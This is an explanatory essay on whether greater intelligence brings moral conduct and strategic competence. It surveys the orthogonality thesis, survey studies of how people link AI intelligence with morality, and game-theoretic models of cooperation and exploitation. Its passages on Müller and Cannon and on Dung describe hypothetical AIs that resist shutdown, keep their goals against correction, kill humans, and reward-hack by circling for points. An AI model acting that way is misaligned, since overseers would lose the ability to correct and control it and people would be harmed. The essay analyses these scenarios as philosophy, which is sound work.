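# Does greater intelligence bring better ethics and strategic understanding?

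## The claim and what it assumes

Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether more intelligent agents are also morally better. In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates held that virtue is a form of knowledge and that nobody does wrong knowingly, which would make wickedness a kind of mistake. The idea has returned in discussions of extraterrestrial life and artificial intelligence, where people infer from an agent's capability how it will treat those weaker than itself. They often add that such an agent would avoid pointless conflict because it would understand game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose.

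Applied to extraterrestrials, the argument is that a species able to spread through a galaxy must have understood ethics and game theory to master dangerous technology without destroying itself, so humans would have little to fear from meeting it. In *Ethics for Extraterrestrials*, the journalist Robert Wright considers a version in which a species has to pass a severe moral test before it can reach high technology. He doesn't find this reassuring, because if most species fail the test, humanity probably will too. *The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021) is more hopeful, and argues that ethics and empathy grow with the complexity of the networks that lead a civilisation.

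Applied to AI, the argument is that a machine able to overpower humanity would be too wise to misuse its power. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, sets out the reasoning clearly before arguing against it. Smarter beings reason and learn better, and that should include reasoning and learning about morality. If wiping out humanity is wrong, a superintelligence ought to notice. (And if it concluded that human extinction really was the morally best outcome, Dung adds, then humans arguably should not resist.)

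In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends a milder view. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them. He grants that a brilliant machine could care only about making paperclips, but he thinks someone would normally have to work to separate its intelligence from its goals to that degree.

Aaronson's caution affects how to test the claim. A single brilliant villain disproves the claim that intelligence *must* bring goodness, but is only weak evidence against the claim that intelligence *tends* to bring goodness. Challenging the second claim requires evidence of how often intelligence and goodness occur together, and why.

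### Four links

Either way, the expectation rests on four separate steps:

1. Intelligence leads to moral understanding, the ability to work out and state what is right, whether or not one cares.
2. Moral understanding leads to moral conduct. For this an agent needs moral motivation: it must be moved to do what it judges right.
3. Intelligence leads to strategic understanding, which means knowing how one's own results depend on the choices of others who are also choosing.
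4. Strategic understanding leads to strategic competence, which means getting good results from such situations in practice, under uncertainty, time pressure and one's own biases.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails. Take a child who does not realise that stealing hurts the victim, an example from the LessWrong page for *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*. Once the child learns this, the stealing stops. A psychopath can learn the same fact and carry on. Both have gained the same piece of moral understanding, and it changes the conduct only of the one who already cared. (The page's title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.)

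Good conduct can also go with poor strategic understanding. A conscientious government might pay every ransom because it judges that saving each hostage is right, but each payment gives kidnappers a reason to take somebody else.

A person can have strategic understanding without competence. Suppose everyone in a game names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks it through sees that if everybody reasons perfectly, everybody should name zero. But in a room of newcomers the average might be 33, which makes the winning number 22, and the player who worked out the theory and named zero loses.

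The links from intelligence to ethics and strategic understanding can also fail. Bostrom (2012) remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully competent in every domain. Such an agent may not have mastered ethics or bargaining.

### Two meanings of intelligence

In discussions of machines, "intelligence" usually means the ability to get things done. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) distilled the common features of ten definitions of human intelligence from psychology into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Bostrom's working definition is similar, with intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Neither definition specifies what the goals are.

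In studies of people, "intelligence" means the score on a cognitive test. Such scores are among the most stable measurements in psychology, as Legg and Hutter point out, and they predict academic performance well. But an IQ only gives a person's position within a population, because test makers set the average at 100 and scale everyone else around it. Legg and Hutter rejected it as a measure for machines because one machine might outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and the distribution would keep shifting as technology improved.

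Writers easily shift between these meanings. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at means-ends reasoning. The choice of definition affects the four links. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and the environment contains other agents, then strategic competence is partly intelligence by definition. Moral conduct is not, because the definition doesn't specify which goals. So anyone who begins with "an AI able to overpower humanity" has assumed a good deal about its strategic competence but nothing about its moral conduct.

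Evidence about test scores may not apply to goal-achieving machines, partly because it comes from humans, who differ from one another much less than they suppose. Bostrom gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical, and they are close neighbours in the space of possible minds. If high-scoring people turned out to be more honest than low-scoring people, that would be a finding about creatures who mostly already share empathy, shame and a need for company. It would not show what extra intelligence does in an agent that has none of these.

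The other reason is measurement. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers who give human tests to language models get a number without knowing what it measures. A psychologist calibrates a test on a particular population and must check for measurement invariance before using it on another. This means that among subjects with the same true level of the trait, the distribution of scores must be the same in every group. In symbols, *F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)*, where *X* is the test result, *ξ* the underlying trait and *g* the group. Sühr and colleagues give the example of personality questionnaires with reversed items, where agreeing counts towards a trait on one question and against it on another. A model that ticks the same box every time therefore scores near the middle of the scale, as the average human does, but the match doesn't reflect a shared personality.

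A machine that reaches its goals by methods no human uses is also poor evidence about how a high IQ affects a person.

### Do people infer goodness from intelligence?

Many people seem to believe this, and Simon Myers and Jim Everett have measured how strongly. Their paper *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, published in the journal *Experimental Philosophy* in 2026, reports nine studies. They preregistered all nine, filing their plans before collecting data. They give the total number of participants as 3,895, though the samples they list for each study add up to 3,913.

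In four pilot studies, participants read optimistic or pessimistic expert forecasts about AI, descriptions of a more or less intelligent system, or an account of a sudden breakthrough. In every pilot, greater intelligence led participants to expect greater morality. Myers and Everett acknowledge an obvious flaw in one pilot. The more intelligent AI had shown its intelligence by advancing vaccine research, so participants may have been responding to the good deed. The later studies described intelligence in general terms.

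The main studies used an imaginary AI called OmegaAI and an imaginary man called Tom. In Study 1a (695 participants), people read that experts had found one of the two to be either extremely high or very low in intelligence or morality, then gave ratings on seven-point scales. Those who read about high intelligence expected more morality than those who read about low intelligence. The effect size, partial eta squared, was 0.11, meaning the description accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors. A description of high morality also raised expected intelligence, and this effect was slightly larger (0.15).

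In Study 1b, 739 participants rated the morality of an agent that went from very low to superhuman intelligence. The agent was either Tom, who took a pill, or an AI, whose engineers made an advance in machine learning. Morality ratings rose by only 0.22 of a point, but the rise was 0.89 of a point larger for the AI than for Tom.

"Moral" is ambiguous, though. A participant who calls a clever machine more moral may mean only that it knows the rules better, which is a reasonable belief. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately, in Studies 2a and 2b, about moral competence (knowing norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, explaining why an act was wrong) and moral motivation (concern to avoid harm, wanting to help, fairness). That division closely matches the first two links. They also told participants to take "intelligence" strictly as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those might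 be.

In Study 2a (353 participants), greater intelligence raised expected competence (partial eta squared of 0.50) and, to a lesser extent, expected motivation (0.16). In Study 2b (362 participants), the agent became more intelligent partway through, and expected moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. Trust in the AI rose by 1.05 standard deviations, while trust in Tom did not reliably change.

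Study 3 directly measured how 365 participants expected the boost in intelligence to change the agent's other qualities. They expected moral motivation to increase in both the AI (by 0.92 standard deviations) and the man (by 0.89).

The results on danger were mixed. Participants in Study 2b thought the AI was slightly less dangerous after its boost, while participants in Study 3 thought the boost would make it more dangerous. Myers and Everett suggest that people see a more intelligent AI as better intentioned but also able to do more damage.

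These results come from online volunteers in Britain who read short descriptions and filled in scales, which leaves open how they would treat a real system. The descriptions gave little information apart from intelligence, so participants had one main cue for guessing at morality. In the main studies with a boost, the agent also began at "very low" intelligence. An agent at that level may not grasp what harm is, and it is sensible to expect more concern about harm from one that does. Two of the pilots avoid this problem because they started from an AI comparable to current models, and a leap in its intelligence still raised its expected morality. But those two pilots asked about morality as a whole, so they cannot show whether people expected the more intelligent AI to care more or only to know more. Myers and Everett also cite earlier work in which people associated superhuman cognitive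 enhancement in humans with *im*morality, so people do not always infer better morality from greater intelligence.

Still, the instructions defined intelligence carefully, so the finding on motivation is hard to explain as a confusion about words. People seem to assume a link from understanding to conduct without being given any reason for it. We cannot learn from a survey of opinion whether they are right, because that depends on the agents themselves.

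### The basic vocabulary of game theory

The two strategic links need a few technical terms, the most famous of which is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so two self-interested suspects both confess and serve five years each instead of one. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting".

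Mutual confession is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium isn't necessarily fair or good, and this one is worse for both players than another possible outcome.

In a repeated game, the same players meet again and again, and each can respond to what the other did earlier. This gives them a reason to cooperate, since a player who defects in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. But suppose both know that there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Reasoning this way from the last round to the first is called backward induction. The argument fails if nobody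 knows which round will be the last, because it has to start from that round.

The players in the ten-round game do badly because they reason well. Two players who couldn't follow the argument might cooperate for nine rounds and do better.

### Cooperation is only a proxy for ethics

Researchers studying whether intelligent people behave well often count how frequently they cooperate in games like these. Cooperation is easy to count and overlaps with decency, but cooperating isn't always ethical. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players who cooperate are two suspected criminals keeping quiet.

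A cartel works the same way. Each firm could win customers by undercutting the others, but keeps its price high because the rest do. For the firms, this is a dilemma solved by patience and trust, but their customers pay more as a result. Soldiers cooperate at far greater risk to themselves, holding a line that each would be safer abandoning, and their discipline is as useful for conquest as for defence.

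Ethics can also require defection, as when an employee reports a fraud and betrays colleagues who were counting on silence. Much of morality also concerns beings who can offer nothing in return, such as animals or people not yet born, so there is no repeated game to play with them.

This leaves a gap in arguments that infer shared values from game theory. *Alien Axiology*, a forum post, proposes that all intelligent life tends towards a common framework of values, partly because every species faces similar resource limits and similar games. Even if that is right about how members of a species come to treat one another, a civilisation could keep the peace among its own trillions of members by these means and still clear an inhabited planet for building material, if the inhabitants had no way to reward or punish it.

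### What the evidence can settle

No one has observed a spacefaring species or a superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. Philosophical argument can establish whether intelligence and ethics are necessarily linked, or whether a clever agent without morals is even coherent, but not how often the two go together. Bostrom says his thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easy they are to build. Similarly, the theorems of game theory follow strictly from the players' payoffs and what they know, but whether real agents face those payoffs is an empirical question.

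Laboratory experiments put real people into such games, usually for small sums. Experimenters can assign the rules at random to learn their effects, but they can't assign intelligence that way, so differences between high and low scorers may come from schooling, family or wealth. Population records have the same weakness but cover more serious conduct, such as crime. Clever offenders may also be harder to catch, which would bias the records. Historical cases involve the highest stakes but are the fewest, and the person making the argument usually chooses them.

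Tests of language models are the only direct evidence about machines. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on AI benchmarks, sets out several standards for judging such tests. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its makers intend. Ecological validity is whether the result applies to real settings, and predictive validity is whether it predicts later performance. A model's excellent answer to an ethics question is evidence of moral understanding, but much weaker evidence of how the model will act when it has a task to finish and the means to cheat. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret because, as Myers and Everett point out, developers spend heavily on training their most capable models to behave well. Intelligence and good conduct could therefore rise together across a company's products even if neither affected the other.

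## Does knowing what is right move an agent to do it?

The moral philosopher Peter Singer gave one of the best-known arguments that reasoning itself leads people towards better conduct. His book *The Expanding Circle* (1981) starts from the fact that people who live in groups have to justify themselves to one another. Suppose a hunter takes the largest share of the meat. He can't persuade the others by saying that he likes meat, because they like it too. He has to give a reason they could accept, perhaps that he did the most dangerous work, and he must then accept the same reason when somebody else does that work.

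People who argue like this get used to treating their own interests as counting no more than anyone else's. Sooner or later someone asks why only members of the group should count, since outsiders suffer just as much. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. On his account, the circle of concern can widen from family and tribe to nation, then to humanity, and then to animals.

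This is a plausible story about a social species. But the hunter begins to reason only because the others can make trouble for him, and an agent that needs nobody's consent lacks that motive. The hunter might also learn to produce impartial justifications without caring about them, as a good lawyer can.

Peter Railton, another philosopher, suggests a connection that doesn't depend on having to answer to others. In a passage Dung quotes, he proposes that a mind may learn to respond to evidence and to the ethical features of a situation together, with each ability depending on the other. An example of an ethical feature is that an act would hurt somebody. A machine that became generally intelligent would then tend to become ethically responsive too, and that responsiveness would be hard to remove without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits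 of psychopaths.

If he is right, a brilliant and amoral machine would be possible but unusual. But a con artist also responds to loneliness, by spotting it quickly and using it. To learn about the world, an agent may need to notice what hurts people without needing to care about it. The evidence from psychopaths concerns humans, in whom noticing and caring usually develop together.

### Could a clever machine fail to question its goal?

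Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. To explain why a machine would escape human control, they assume it has general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have. To explain why it would pursue a foolish goal forever, they assume it has only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals without examining them.

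Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. According to the usual story, this machine works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never realises that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon call this limit on its reasoning arbitrary. An adult playing chess with a small child can step back from the game and decide to let the child win, and a machine that can step back far enough to think about its power supply should be able to do that too.

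Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an agent can consider a thought without concluding that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Whether a superintelligence would agree that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal, depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, and the machine will reject it. If it means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine may well accept the claim but keep pursuing wins at Go, because that is what it cares about.

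So Müller and Cannon's argument requires both the ability to reflect on goals and a standard of value that would move an agent regardless of what it already wanted.

### An argument from moral truth

Objective moral truths might provide such a standard. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Häggström had already considered this possibility, and his 2021 paper sets out what it would take:

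1. Objective moral truths exist. This is moral realism.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Knowing them compels any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on them. This is a strong form of moral internalism.

If all three premises hold, a superintelligence that started out wanting only paperclips would give up that goal, unless a world full of paperclips happened to be morally ideal. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He points out that it describes a very benign universe, in which the laws of nature guarantee that any matter arranged intelligently enough will work for the good.

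Even then, humans might not survive. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the balance of pleasure over pain. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very inefficient at that. Someone who trusts a superintelligence because it would be moral is therefore also assuming that acting morally would leave humans alive.

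One argument for the second premise compares morality with mathematics. *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus, and that if it can discover mathematical truths, which no one can see or touch, it should be able to discover moral truths too. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objects that reasoning makes a set of beliefs more coherent, but there may be many coherent sets, and the true one doesn't look any different from the others. An agent that starts with the wrong beliefs could therefore reason perfectly and never reach the truth. The post's author replies that reasoning can also grasp truths that were nowhere in one's earlier beliefs. They disagree about how moral knowledge works, and would still disagree even if they agreed on everything about machines.

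A recent version of the argument leaves the third premise unsupported. *Against Coercion* (2026) claims that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also stresses that moral agents can break moral rules, and that praise and blame make sense only because they can. If so, an AI could be a genuine moral agent and know the rules, yet still break them.

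### Bostrom's thesis and Hume's account of desire

The orthogonality thesis is the standard statement of the opposing view. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, an extremely intelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a single island. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

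This draws on an idea from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes the building is on fire will run only if she also wants to live. Likewise, the belief that murder is wrong will restrain only a person who wants to avoid doing wrong. Greater intelligence may bring better beliefs, but on Hume's account it doesn't bring that desire.

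Bostrom thinks his thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. An agent could have a stronger desire that overrode those beliefs, a very intelligent agent might never form them, or its mind might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. *The domain of orthogonality* disputes this, and argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. They would if high intelligence always brought a full grasp of those truths. Bostrom escapes the objection because he defines intelligence as purely instrumental, and an agent might have that without whatever further faculty moral insight requires.

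An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how much depends on that definition. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows exactly how bad the agony will feel. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* treats this as a mistake that a fully rational agent would correct, and predicts that such an agent would give up paperclips in the same way. For Bostrom, it doesn't matter whether the man is irrational, because he could still be superb at planning his life around his strange preference. Other people would have to deal with his plans whether or not philosophers called them rational.

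### Why a goal resists argument

Dung defends the orthogonality thesis against Railton and against Müller and Cannon by distinguishing an ability from a goal. A superintelligence might answer moral questions better than any human and write the best papers on ethics. But if all it wants is paperclips, it will use that skill when doing so helps it make them.

It will also have a reason to keep its current goal. Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If his goal changed, he might join the other side, and his old team would be less likely to win. Changing his goal is therefore a bad idea by the standard of the goal he has now. Häggström applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The maximiser can compare the two goals only by asking which would lead to more paperclips.

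The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above that test. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal must have been something more like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up" all along. He admits that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, and the Tall Order would undermine that assumption.

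An agent may have good reason to change its goal, but the reason needn't be moral. In Häggström's example, a stronger machine orders the paperclip maximiser to start caring about ecosystems. The stronger machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but it gets a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip maximiser rewrites its goal for the sake of the paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that machines in fierce competition might all end up with nearly the same goals, chosen for their effect on other agents. A machine's later goal would then no longer depend on its original one, but the change wouldn't make the machine any kinder.

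Humans are a harder case because they sometimes reflect on what they want most and change it. Dung suggests that a human's final goals may be basic drives, such as the drive to eat, which nobody gives up through reasoning. But a hunger striker acts against that drive on principle, and a machine that overrode its drive to make paperclips in the same way would be much less of a threat. Dung also suggests that humans and machines may simply differ in whether reflection can change their final goals.

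Häggström offers a better explanation of the difference. Humans don't know exactly what their final goals are, so they try out different ones and let other people influence them. If so, the argument for goal stability works best for an agent with a single, clearly defined goal. An agent with vague or conflicting goals has to work out what it wants, and moral reasoning could affect the answer.

### The amoralist

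Internalists connect moral judgement with conduct in another way, by holding that the motivation comes with the judgement. Philosophers usually test this view with the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but has no motivation to act on it. She can tell her friends what they ought to do and publish good papers on ethics. An ethics professor who gives in to temptation as often as other people is a milder case, because he may be motivated to do the right thing and still fail to do it. Dung suggests that psychopaths might be real amoralists.

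Externalists think the amoralist makes real moral judgements but lacks the desire to follow them. Strong internalists reject this, because they hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation, or at least a reason, to do it. They usually accept that people like the amoralist exist, but deny that her moral judgements are sincere. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that she uses words like "ought" in inverted commas, so that "I ought to keep my promise" means roughly "this is what people call my duty".

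Dung applies this to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalists can insist that it never made a sincere moral judgement, but the harm is the same either way. The machine lacked the motivation to refrain from killing, and more intelligence wouldn't necessarily have supplied it.

Dung's reply works against internalism as he defines it, a view about what counts as a moral judgement. It doesn't refute Häggström's third premise, which is about what any sufficiently intelligent agent will do once it knows the moral truth. That claim is much harder to believe. Ordinary internalism allows an agent to feel some motivation to spare humanity and a stronger one to make paperclips. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

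*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* replies that clever psychopaths prove little about a superintelligence, just as disagreement among clever people about the nature of consciousness doesn't show that a perfectly rational mind would fail to settle the question. This is fair, but it also means that clever, kind humans are weak evidence that a superintelligence would be kind.

### What philosophers believe

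In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed professional philosophers. Dung reports that about 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality and moral judgement, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on motivation, with 41% for internalism and 45% for externalism. The split was similar among all 1,429 philosophers who responded to the question, for whom PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* records 41% for internalism, 39% for externalism and about 12% undecided.

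The argument from moral truth requires both realism and internalism. If metaethicists' answers to the two questions were independent, about 27% would accept both (0.65 × 0.41). The real share is probably lower, because Dung thinks moral realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists. This is his judgement, as the survey totals he cites don't show how individuals answered both questions. The internalism question also covered every strength of the view, so even fewer may believe that moral knowledge compels an agent to act.

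Majority opinion doesn't settle the matter, but anyone who expects a superintelligence to act morally because it knows what is right is relying on a premise that most specialists don't accept, even in its weaker forms.

### Possible, likely, or likely under actual training

People who disagree about orthogonality are often talking about different claims. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises writers who defend a claim about theoretical possibility and then proceed as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. There are at least three claims to keep apart:

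- **Possible:** a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
- **Likely:** a highly intelligent agent, however it came about, may well have goals that ignore morality.
- **Likely under actual training:** the methods that developers really use may well produce such an agent.

Only an argument for a necessary connection can refute the claim about possibility. The Tall Order would refute it if it were true, at least on a broad definition of intelligence. Singer and Railton describe tendencies, so they don't try to refute it. *General purpose intelligence* defends a somewhat stronger claim, that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal, and likewise for any superintelligence they could create. This leaves open which goals they will choose or produce by accident. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more cautiously,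 as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't *guarantee* that it will care about human welfare or the moral good.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends orthogonality by separating intelligence, the ability to work within a given goal, from wisdom, the ability to judge whether the goal is worth the effort. These definitions are reasonable, but they can't answer Müller and Cannon's question of whether a mind that could do everything humans do would in fact lack wisdom.

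Their argument, like Singer's and Railton's, has more force against the claim about likelihood. So does Aaronson's observation that few of the greatest scientists supported the Nazis. Aaronson also finds it odd that a machine would master moral philosophy to deceive people but never use it to question its own goal.

Häggström, drawing on a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, considers how an agent's goal may shift as the agent reflects, and perhaps eventually settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is right, it always settles on the true morality. It could also be that goals settle in only a limited number of places, and an agent's starting point determines which one it reaches.

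Some critics of orthogonality expect goals to converge on something other than morality. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition favours agents that aim to expand their own intelligence and keep their options open. It predicts that the end point, if there is one, will be neither human morality nor making paperclips. A person could therefore reject the orthogonality thesis and still be as worried about AI as Bostrom is.

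*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects any separation of intelligence from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is the kind of objection Dung asks for, since he says critics must show that an agent needs particular goals to acquire certain abilities. But an organism can learn what it needs to survive and flourish without coming to care about others, as a tiger does when it learns to hunt deer.

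Dung's main evidence from actual training is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Developers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become excellent at earning it. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Their skill at earning points gave them no reason to evaluate whether the points were worth earning.

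Language models are a more hopeful case, since they also learn from human writing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we shouldn't assume that a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality or human instructions. Language models already show a high degree of moral understanding, which the paper says makes them much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will follow a careless order literally, but it doesn't address the case of a machine that understands exactly what people want and has a different aim.

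The same gap appears in *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI on situations from science fiction. The paper claims that its data challenge the orthogonality thesis, because systems that approach general intelligence naturally acquire common sense, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. But in its analysis of bad decisions by fictional machines, a lack of common sense accounts for only 3.7% of cases, while conflicting goals account for 11.9%. Fiction is weak evidence about real machines, but common sense wouldn't resolve conflicting goals in either real or fictional ones.

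Developers can teach a system to play a video game with almost any reward, but Dung leaves open whether only some rewards can produce a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If so, a machine's abilities would limit its goals after all, and researchers would have to find out whether the remaining goals are any better for humans.

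## What game theory says clever agents will do

A selfish superintelligence might still treat others well because it expects fighting to be wasteful and cooperation to benefit it more in the long run. Game theory is a good way to test this idea because its standard models assume players who care only about their own payoffs and never make reasoning mistakes. If such players can still end up exploiting or fighting one another, more intelligence can't guarantee peace.

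### One dilemma, played once

Suppose you and another player each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives your points, and the other player faces the same table.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 48 | 12 |
| **You defect** | 50 | 25 |

These payoffs come from Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos reused them in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016) to compare players of different intelligence.

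As in the suspects' dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does. Defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating against a cooperator and 13 more against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 25 points each, instead of the 48 each would get if both cooperated. A more intelligent player may see this sooner but will still defect.

### Repetition and punishment

Now suppose each round has a probability *d* of being followed by another. The game lasts 1/(1 − *d*) rounds on average, or four rounds if *d* is 0.75. The players don't know which round will be the last, so they can't use backward induction, which starts from a known last round.

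Repetition allows punishment. The harshest version is the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. If you face a grim player and always cooperate, you can expect

48 + 48*d* + 48*d*² + … = 48/(1 − *d*).

If you defect straight away, you get 50 once and 25 in every later round:

50 + 25*d* + 25*d*² + … = 50 + 25*d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − *d*) shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 48 ≥ 50 − 25*d*, or *d* ≥ 0.08. If you defect, you gain 2 points now but lose 23 in every later round, so an 8% chance of another round is enough to deter you. When *d* is at least 0.08, two grim players are in equilibrium and cooperate for as long as the game lasts.

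This is encouraging, but it assumes that you know the other player is grim. Suppose instead that the other player is equally likely to be grim or to defect in every round, and you have to choose one of those two strategies yourself. Against a constant defector, being grim costs you 13 points, because you get 12 instead of 25 in the first round and then defect like the other player. Against a grim player, being grim gains you (25*d* − 2)/(1 − *d*) points compared with always defecting. The possible gain matches the possible loss when

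25*d* − 2 = 13(1 − *d*),

which gives *d* = 15/38, or about 0.39. Above that, cooperation is the better bet, and game theorists call it "risk dominant". Dal Bó and Fréchette note that the threshold stays the same if tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, replaces the grim strategy.

By the same calculation, when *d* is 0.2, a player should cooperate only if they think there is at least a 78% chance that the other player is grim. When *d* is 0.75, a 16% chance is enough. Patient players who expect to keep meeting therefore need little trust to cooperate, which is the best argument in game theory for expecting selfish agents to get along.

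### The bad equilibrium remains

Always defecting is also an equilibrium, however high *d* is. If the other player will defect in every round whatever you do, cooperating gets you 12 instead of 25 and doesn't change what happens afterwards. Two perfectly rational players who expect each other to defect will therefore both defect, confirming their expectations.

Intelligent players can't ensure cooperation simply by talking and agreeing to it. A player who plans to defect also wants you to cooperate, because he then gets 50 instead of 25. He will make the same promise as an honest player, so you learn little from hearing it.

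In other equilibria, one player exploits the other. Let *d* be 0.75, and suppose Ann cooperates in every round while Bob defects in the first round and every second round after that. If either breaks the pattern, both defect from then on. At the start, Ann can expect about 110 points if she accepts this and 100 if she refuses and both defect throughout. She also does better by sticking to the pattern in the rounds when Bob cooperates. Bob can expect about 197, slightly more than the 192 he would get from full cooperation. Neither gains by changing strategy, so Ann's best response is to put up with the exploitation even though she understands exactly what Bob is doing.

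This is an example of a general result, the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of behavior that gives each of them more than they could secure alone can be an equilibrium. In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches". They also report that most people won't necessarily cooperate just because cooperation can be an equilibrium. We can't predict the equilibrium from theory alone, because it depends on what the players believe about each other, and those beliefs may come from their history or culture.

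### A victim who cannot punish

In all these games, a player who defects can expect to suffer for it. But suppose one side is so much stronger that the other can't hurt it or withhold anything it needs. Once the stronger side defects, it gets 50 in that round and every later one.

The stronger side now compares 48/(1 − *d*) from cooperating with 50/(1 − *d*) from defecting. Defecting pays more for every *d* below 1, so no continuation probability sustains cooperation. A longer future doesn't help the victim, because it only gives the stronger side more rounds to collect the extra 2 points.

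Partial punishment can still work. If the victim can hold the stronger side to *x* points a round after a defection, cooperation is worthwhile when

*d* ≥ 2/(50 − *x*).

This gives the earlier threshold of 0.08 when *x* is 25. The threshold rises to 0.2 when *x* is 40 and to about 0.67 when *x* is 47. When *x* is 48 or more, no possible *d* is high enough. The victim can therefore be weaker than the other side, as long as it can make the other side lose more by defecting than it gains.

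A selfish but powerful agent might have other reasons to behave well. A third party might punish it, it might be unsure how helpless the victim is, or trade with the victim might be worth more than robbing it. In the last case the payoffs are different, so there is no dilemma. All these reasons depend on the agent's circumstances. If none of them applies, better strategic understanding will only make the agent more certain that it can defect safely.

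### Why rational parties go to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders would go to war when fighting harms both sides and they could settle instead. He set aside wars caused by irrational leaders, and by leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Greater intelligence might cure the first problem, though not the second.

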